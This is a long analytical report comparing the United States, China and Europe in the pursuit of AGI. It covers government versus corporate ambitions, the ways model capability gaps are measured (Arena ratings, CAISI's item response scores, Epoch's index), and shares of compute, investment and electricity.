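There is also a serious case that China's government is pursuing AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, have argued for several years that Chinese state-funded scientists are pursuing general AI by routes that Western observers overlook because they look for bigger language models. Some of these scientists take ideas from the brain, and others want AI to learn by acting in a physical environment. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the city's support, works on such alternatives. Its director, Zhu Songchun, proposed in 2023 that China give general AI the status it once gave to its nuclear bombs and first satellite. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing general AI.

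Hannas and Chang's argument weakens some of the evidence for the deployment reading. If Beijing expects AGI to come from a different kind of system, a shortage of giant clusters is weak evidence about its ambitions. The official documents also fit this argument. The five-year plan uses the plural "pathways", and in AI Plus the State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration".

Still, a government can fund several lines of research to keep an option open without racing to be first, as governments do with fusion energy. Zhu's proposal shows that a prominent scientist wanted a crash programme, but it also suggests that China did not have one in 2023. There is no deadline, no dedicated budget on the scale of the leading companies' spending, and no sign that the institutes can secure the best researchers and chips.

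A harder objection is that China may put deployment first only because it cannot get enough chips to do anything else. Brookings accepts that this is part of the explanation. If so, Beijing's priorities could change as soon as it can get more chips. But when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. That decision would make sense if Beijing expected a contest lasting decades, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have taken every chip on offer.

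The evidence suggests that the Chinese state is mainly trying to deploy AI, while several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI. Aschenbrenner, who wanted an American crash programme, did not assume that China already had one, and wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised.

### Washington's race is mostly corporate

American officials use much stronger language than Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) says that "breakaway tech dominance" is the default, though often unstated, ambition of many American leaders. On this view, mastering AI first would increase American power over China in every area, and American values would then spread without further effort. Drexel doubts that either country can get far enough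 ahead for this to happen.

The US government's projects are much more modest than its language. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to connect national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data so that scientists can use AI to make discoveries faster. That is closer to China's AI Plus than to a project to build AGI. The Pentagon is a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that others have made.

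The large sums are private. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, about 800 times the maximum value of those four Pentagon contracts. Much of that spending serves ordinary cloud customers, so not all of it is aimed at AGI. Trump presented Stargate, a data-centre project worth up to $500 billion, at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors.

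Companies also decide what to train, when to start and when a model is ready for release. When Sacks replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown, he assumed that company executives would decide whether to build superintelligence.

A national race can rely on private companies. Private contractors built the spacecraft that took Americans to the Moon, but President Kennedy set the goal and the deadline, Congress paid for it, and NASA chose how to do it. The federal government has not publicly done any of these things for AGI. It has approved power plants, removed rules, restricted chip sales and bought AI companies' products. These measures help American companies in a race they would be running anyway.

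### Europe wants its own frontier AI

The European Commission mainly worries about depending on others. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over, and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, most of it private. Part of the money would pay for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very big models. She compared the scheme to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published that April, described the next generation of frontier models as a step towards AGI and presented the gigafactories as the way to train them in Europe.

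That is a clearer reference to AGI than anything in China's AI Plus targets. Von der Leyen also seems to expect rapid progress. In May 2025 she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. But the Commission did not respond with anything like a crash programme. Its Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, is mainly about getting hospitals, factories and public offices to use AI, with a smaller initiative for frontier models. Europe wants to be able to build such models, but it has not made building AGI first its goal.

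Mistral does not claim that goal either. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God" and that he was an atheist. Google's DeepMind, the laboratory in Europe most committed to AGI, is outside the EU.

### Companies compete with their neighbours

American developers would compete with each other even without Chinese rivals, because OpenAI loses as much revenue when a customer leaves for Anthropic as when one leaves for DeepSeek. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies make competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 was trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul says these companies compete "as ferociously with one another as with their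 overseas rivals".

Companies also compete across borders. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. American companies responded as they would to any cheaper rival, and they would have had to respond even if DeepSeek had not been Chinese.

These companies often have owners, customers and staff from other countries. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges. Alibaba is one of them, so an American pension fund could profit if Alibaba reached AGI first. Mistral, a French company, has American investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. Airbnb, based in San Francisco, runs its customer service agent largely on Alibaba's model. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the *New York Times*.

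It is becoming harder for AI investment and researchers to move between countries, though. Since January 2025, American rules have restricted investment in some Chinese AI companies. In March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. An AI researcher's nationality mattered little in 2020, but it may now determine where they can work.

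The best argument for still treating the race as one between countries is that a government could take control late. Companies might do all the work until AGI was close, and officials could then step in once they understood its value. Washington has legal tools it could start with. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, that made developers report on their most powerful models. Trump later revoked it. Beijing can act through shareholdings, regulators and a Party that companies cannot refuse for long. It is also building a national system to monitor computing power and schedule its use. Schaefer sees that system as a way to stop chips from sitting idle, but it could also help to gather them for one enormous training run.

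If a government did step in, its country would matter a great deal for who controls AGI, but less for who reaches it first, because a company would already have done most of the work. Describing AGI development as a race between countries tends to merge these two questions. A company in San Francisco or Hangzhou could reach AGI first without its government having tried to win the race, and the government could still intervene soon afterward.

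### What would show that a government had begun to race

In China, the clearest sign that the government was trying to reach AGI first would be secrecy. DeepSeek and Alibaba give away models that American companies can download and build on. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its best laboratory keep doing that. An order from Beijing to stop publishing the strongest models, pool the companies' researchers, or move chips from ordinary businesses to a single training project would be strong evidence. A company's own decision to stop publishing would be weaker evidence, because it might only want to charge more.

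Signs that the United States government was trying to reach AGI first would include a federal budget for building it, required security clearances for researchers working on it, and officials with the power to decide when a training run starts. Government ownership of a model's weights would be an even clearer sign. Europe has no developer at the frontier, so the Commission or several member states would have to pick a team, give it most of the available chips and set it a capability target.

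A secret programme could hide some of this, but it would be hard to hide all of it. Frontier training needs huge amounts of electricity, many thousands of chips and well-known researchers, and colleagues would notice if those researchers stopped attending conferences. More subsidies, bigger military contracts and more speeches about winning would be much weaker evidence that governments are trying to reach AGI first, because governments also do these things for other industries, such as shipbuilding.

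## Whose models are ahead, and by how much?

American companies make the most capable AI models, and published estimates of their lead over Chinese companies range from 3% to nine months. On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. New American models explain some of the difference between these estimates, but much of it comes from using different units and tests. On one widely used index, the same gap can be expressed as 3% or as four to five months.

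### What a gap of 3% means

Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, concluded in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and put it at 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

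As in chess, the difference between two Arena ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. A 39-point lead gives the stronger model a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>), or about 56%. Expressing that lead as a percentage is almost useless for comparing the models, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the win rates the same but shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4%.

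The win rate measures which answers people prefer on the questions they happen to ask. If both models answer an everyday question correctly, people vote on style. Their votes are poor evidence about whether a model can finish a day's programming without help.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also estimates the gap as a percentage. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). A series of estimates on the same scale is more useful than a single figure because it shows that Chinese models were catching up, but it doesn't show how long they would need to draw level.

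### How CAISI measures the gap in months

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters released that month. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI ran the model itself, on cloud servers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up. It gave the models the same agent software and budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The nine tests covered five domains. The questions in two of the tests are not public, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

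| Test | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
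| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine such results into one number, CAISI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

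p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. That chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI found the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

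CAISI then converts ability into points. The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and under this formula they equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. If you divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability is left. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. Tripling the odds 2.3 times multiplies them by 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 12.5. (CAISI's later reports give a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which is slightly steeper and makes it about 14.)

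This difference in ability produces a small gap in scores on easy tests and a large one on hard tests. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. But if DeepSeek solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time. This is one reason the two models are within a few points of each other in mathematics and more than 30 points apart on PortBench.

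The last step is to find the first American model to reach DeepSeek's level. That was roughly GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The lag in months therefore depends on both the gap in points and how fast American models improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999. GPT-5.5 came out less than three months later, and the American frontier rose by about 260 points between the two releases.

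On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That gap is much smaller than the eight months found on the tests that CAISI chose.

### Are CAISI's tests fair?

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the competition, so its choice of tests deserves as much suspicion as DeepSeek's. CAISI built two of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cybersecurity test, from a sample of the tasks.

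Another objection is that mathematics and cyber security counted equally, although three of the nine tests were in mathematics, where DeepSeek did well, and only one was in cyber security, where it did badly. GPT-5.5 leads by about 14 percentage points in a simple average of the nine scores, and by 20 points when the five domains are weighted equally. Weighting by domain makes the gap look larger, but it is considerable either way.

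A single ability score also hides how a model's ability varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics but well behind it in cyber security, so a combined score would be of little use to someone who wanted a mathematics assistant.

CAISI replies that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This answers the charge that it looked at the scores and kept the benchmarks that favoured American models. The suite could still have favoured them from the start, because CAISI had to choose which domains to include and how to weight them. But there are good reasons to include hacking and long software tasks, which matter to governments and customers and are harder to game than old exam questions.

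CAISI seems to have tried to get the best out of Chinese models. When it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in mathematics, it used the company's own prompt, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall capabilities, and with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

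### A second opinion from Epoch AI

The best check on CAISI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government that tracks progress in AI. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

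Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 agree closely with CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored 149.2, just below GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was eight and a half months older. Epoch also puts GLM-5.2 about seven months behind, close to CAISI's six. This agreement makes it unlikely that a biased choice of tests explains CAISI's estimates.

Epoch's scores suggest that using DeepSeek V4 Pro to represent China slightly understates the country's progress. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, which is between the scores of American models from October and November 2025. Using that model makes the lag five to six months instead of eight. The difference between the two Chinese models is within the margin of error, so noise in the scores can shift the estimated lag between countries by a couple of months.

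DeepSeek then improved quickly but stayed about eight months behind. An updated V4 Pro scored 155.2 in August, a gain of six points in less than four months. That score matched GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025.

A month of lag also represents more capability than it used to. Epoch estimates that the frontier gained 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and has gained 14 points a year since. A seven-month lag has therefore grown from about 3.5 points to about 8. If progress speeds up while China stays seven months behind, the capability gap widens.

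### Kimi K3, one model with many gaps

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, came closer to the frontier than any other Chinese model in 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that users see. The newsletter writer scaling01 also placed K3 at the frontier in writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

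Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 scored higher than the seven-week-old Claude Opus 4.8 but lower than the five-week-old Fable 5, so on this index it lagged by five to seven weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the belief that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

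Epoch's index gives a longer lag. It puts K3 at 157.3, between American models released in February and March 2026, which makes the lag four to five months. Given the margin of error on K3's score, the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months. Fable 5 led the index with 162.5, and K3 was about 3% below it. That percentage is not meaningful, because Epoch's zero is as arbitrary as Arena's, but a newspaper could use it to report a tiny gap while an analyst used the same scores to report a gap of several months.

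In cyber security K3 was much further behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

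The other test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

These cyber results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on the browser test. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, so a hacker may find a smaller gap between K3 and the American models on public sale. But the tests measure capability, which is what matters for judging who is closer to AGI.

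Some people suspected that K3's benchmark scores overstated its abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral judge, noticed some brittleness that made him suspect Moonshot had tuned the model to popular tests, which he calls "benchmaxxing" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, which carries some weight because it was against the company's interest to say so.

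However, private tests do not always show a large gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test of office work in which all the tasks are private. K3 came second with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574. If these points work like Arena's, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. K3 took nearly an hour per task, though, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

In July, China had almost caught up in web design and office work, but it was about half a year behind overall and further behind in hacking. AGI has to cover most cognitive tasks, so the broad indices and the weak areas are better evidence of progress towards AGI than first place in web design.

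Chinese models have also done well on price, which could matter if the definition of AGI includes a limit on cost. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. But the price advantage shrinks near the frontier. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04.

### Did the gap widen in the autumn?

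Until the autumn, most evidence pointed to a shrinking gap. Britain's AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows that the best Chinese model was six points behind on the Intelligence Index in April 2026. In July the gap was three points. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and came fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

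Artificial Analysis then introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Although the models had not changed, Kimi K3.1 Pro went overnight from 3 points behind the leader to 12, with 46 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

By early December the gap was 18 points. On the Chinese news site ifeng, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 62 each. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best Chinese model, but with 47 points it had dropped to twelfth place, and the top ten models were all American. The gap had grown by 15 points since October, nine because of the new tests and about six because of newer American models.

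The nine points reflect more than an accident of measurement. Artificial Analysis removed physics questions that leading models always solved and added harder work in programming and science, and harder tests widen the gaps between models' scores, as CAISI's formula predicts. On a test of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. On a difficult exam of knowledge and reasoning, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But Kimi came first among all the models on one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer's command line. Qi thinks the new version of the index is reasonable, because complex programming and long independent work are better signs of a model's core ability than answers to factual questions. If he is right, the older index had understated the gap for some time.

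The other six points may be partly temporary. Companies release models at different times, so the gap looks largest just after an American release. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November, while Moonshot's best model was from October. We would need to see another Chinese release or two to know whether China is falling further behind.

The gap can double depending on which Chinese models are counted. In October, Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Among the models that people could download, the best were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 32 points. That was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models.

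We can't confirm Ahmed's nine months from the index's 18-point gap without knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the same tests. He also gave nine months as an upper limit on what might happen, not as a measurement. A nine-month lag would still be within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023. The most defensible estimate is that Chinese models in general were four to eight months behind in the summer of 2026, the period with the best evidence. The autumn results suggest that the lag has since grown. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

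### Where Europe stands

The European Union's best model comes from the French company Mistral. When Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. That makes France third among countries, but far behind the first two. The previous version, Mistral Large 3, scores 9 on an index where the leaders have scored around 60 all year, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. Its score is low partly because it answers without reasoning first.

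Epoch gave Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, a score of 142.5, just below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. That put Mistral 16 months behind the American frontier and about nine months behind the Chinese one. It scored 15 points below Kimi K3, which is slightly more than the frontier gains in a year. These scores predate Mistral Large 4.

In July 2024 Europe was slightly ahead of China. Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5 on the same index, less than four months behind the Americans and just above Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, then the best Chinese model on Epoch's list. Alibaba overtook it that September. Mistral's lag behind the Americans grew to about eight months with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 and had doubled by April 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, because the two later models were medium-sized and the first was its largest. Still, Mistral fell behind Chinese companies that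 started from a similar position in 2024 and kept pace with the frontier.

Europe would be ahead of China if it included Britain and Google DeepMind counted as British, since Gemini 4 Neon was only three points behind the leader in December. Epoch lists DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Artificial Analysis must be counting Gemini as American, since it would otherwise have named Britain instead of France.

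## Who has the computing power, money and people?

Computing power, money and people are a better guide than test scores to who might reach AGI first. A model's scores reflect decisions its developer made months earlier, when it bought chips, ran experiments and started training. The chips companies are installing now will train the models of 2027, so counting them gives some early indication of who will be ahead. Scores also jump when a company releases a model or a tester changes its questions, whereas resources change more steadily.

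Of the three, computing power has the clearest link to capability. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to a December 2026 summary by Our World in Data. The highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly nine times California's legal threshold for a frontier model. The seven models with the highest estimates all came from American companies, but about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

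But a country's lead in computing power is only loosely linked to its lead in AI capability. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If Chinese training runs were about one-seventh the size of American ones, and only compute mattered, China would be about 16 months behind, the time it takes training compute to grow sevenfold at a rate of 4.3-fold a year. The actual lag in the summer of 2026 was four to eight months. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by using efficient methods and learning from other companies' models and papers. American companies also divide their chips among several rival developers and use many of them for advertising and cloud customers.

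Owning the most chips in one place doesn't guarantee the best model. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI, has the world's largest AI data centre, but the three top-scoring models in early December came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Small models sometimes match big ones. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think got results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

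### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. These estimates from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) are based mainly on customs records.

Customs records help track advanced AI chips because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), and officials record where the chips are exported. Many go first to Mexico, where factories build them into servers. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports and Mexico 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. S&P Global (2026) found that 93.9% of Mexico's server exports went to the United States. Counting chips by their first destination would therefore attribute a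 large amount of American compute to Mexico. Customs records also miss chips made and used in China, so Epoch adds an estimate of Chinese production.

The trade records have gaps. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the mismatch as a possible sign of smuggling. Customs forms also list a shipment's value but not its computing power, so analysts have to assume which chips were inside.

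Epoch's October estimate counts chips by location, which can give very different results from counting by owner. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, give the example of Switzerland, whose companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain although only one of the activities they recorded takes place in Switzerland. They add that neither ownership nor location establishes government control. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Europe counts as European by location and American by owner. Chips that a Chinese company rents abroad don't count as Chinese under either method, and Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow such rentals.

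American dominance is about as strong when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They don't use all of it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future with AI. The figure covers data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, and is based on their electrical power. It includes Norway and Britain, so the EU's share is smaller.

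| Estimate | United States | China | Europe | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Not given | Location |
| Epoch AI, large clusters in May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Marginal | Location |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Not given | Not given | Owner |
| Europe 2031, by electrical power | Not given | 11.5% | About 5% | Location for Europe, owner for China |
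| Europe 2031, in H100-equivalents | Not given | About 5% | Not given | Owner |

China's share is about half as large when measured in H100-equivalents rather than power, because its chips need more power for the same work. These figures imply that Chinese-owned compute uses about two and a half times as much electricity per H100-equivalent as everyone else's. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch thinks make up about a third of China's total. Including them would raise China's share to about 7%, closer to the customs estimate.

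Europe may therefore have anywhere from half as much compute as China to about the same amount. Yet in the spring, Mistral's models were about nine months behind China's best. A data centre in Norway does little for European AI developers if an American company owns it and uses it to serve its own customers.

The American share of computing power seems to be rising. 何 reports that the United States got 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

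### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, worked out its size from satellite photographs. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye found that four buildings, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, had enough cooling for AI chips. They excluded others that had too little. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running.

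They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out that the three working buildings would hold about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so Horinger's capacity is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Huawei's Horinger site. Even at the top of the range of estimates, Horinger has only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

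Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed larger ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because little information about it is public. But Horinger is not an outlier. By July 2026, China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

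The size of a single site matters most for the biggest training runs, which are easier when the chips are close together. China could link several sites, or use scattered chips to serve customers and free its best chips for training. A developer with 81,000 H100-equivalents can still train a very strong model, but it can't test as many ideas as a rival with a million.

### Who has the money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. The American companies received 23 times as much, but the difference in what the two countries spend on AI is smaller than that.

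The Chinese figure leaves out government funds, which are a large source of money for Chinese technology companies. It also includes no outside investment in DeepSeek, which took none until June 2026. Private investment also excludes what big companies spend from their own income. Alibaba's $52 billion infrastructure plan alone, though spread over several years, is about four times the Chinese total. The American figure omits the same kind of spending, and four American companies announced $650 billion for 2026. In an online discussion titled *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one participant estimated that American companies were investing four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. This is a rough number from a comment, but a ratio of that size fits better with how close Chinese models are to American ones.

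Revenue shows who can keep spending if investors lose interest. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that the American total is a little inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. It also cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning at a rate of $175 billion a year by June. In late 2025, Mistral and the specialist Chinese developers were each earning less than $1 billion a year.

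Chinese AI startups began with little revenue. In 2024 Zhipu took in $44.4 million and MiniMax $30.5 million, according to Asia Tech Review's *China's top AI startups aren't making much money at all*, while OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $3.7 billion. Low revenue is a bigger problem for a small developer that must buy more chips every year than for a company like Alibaba, which can give a model away and earn money when customers run it on its cloud.

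Most of Europe's money is still only planned. The €200 billion that Ursula von der Leyen announced in 2025 is a target for combined public and private investment, so it isn't comparable to money that American investors have already provided.

### Will China's electricity count later?

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding supply much faster. AI data centres need enormous amounts of power, so some people expect China to overtake the United States once American companies run out of it. A participant in the CloudMatrix discussion gave China "a very serious chance" of moving ahead in both compute and AI after 2030. The participant expected American power shortages to worsen and thought China might by then have mastered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips.

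China is held back today by a shortage of chips, not electricity. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei could not make enough chips even for buyers in China. Extra electricity does help China compensate for inefficient chips. Matching America's present compute with the kind of chips China has now would take about 50 gigawatts, which China's grid could probably supply within a few years, but China has no way to get that many chips.

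The argument is stronger as a forecast about the United States. Europe 2031 expects the world's AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031, with a bit less than 70% of that in the United States. That would be some 250 gigawatts, about a third of the country's record peak demand. If American companies can't get that much power, they will build fewer data centres or put them abroad, as they are already doing in the United Arab Emirates.

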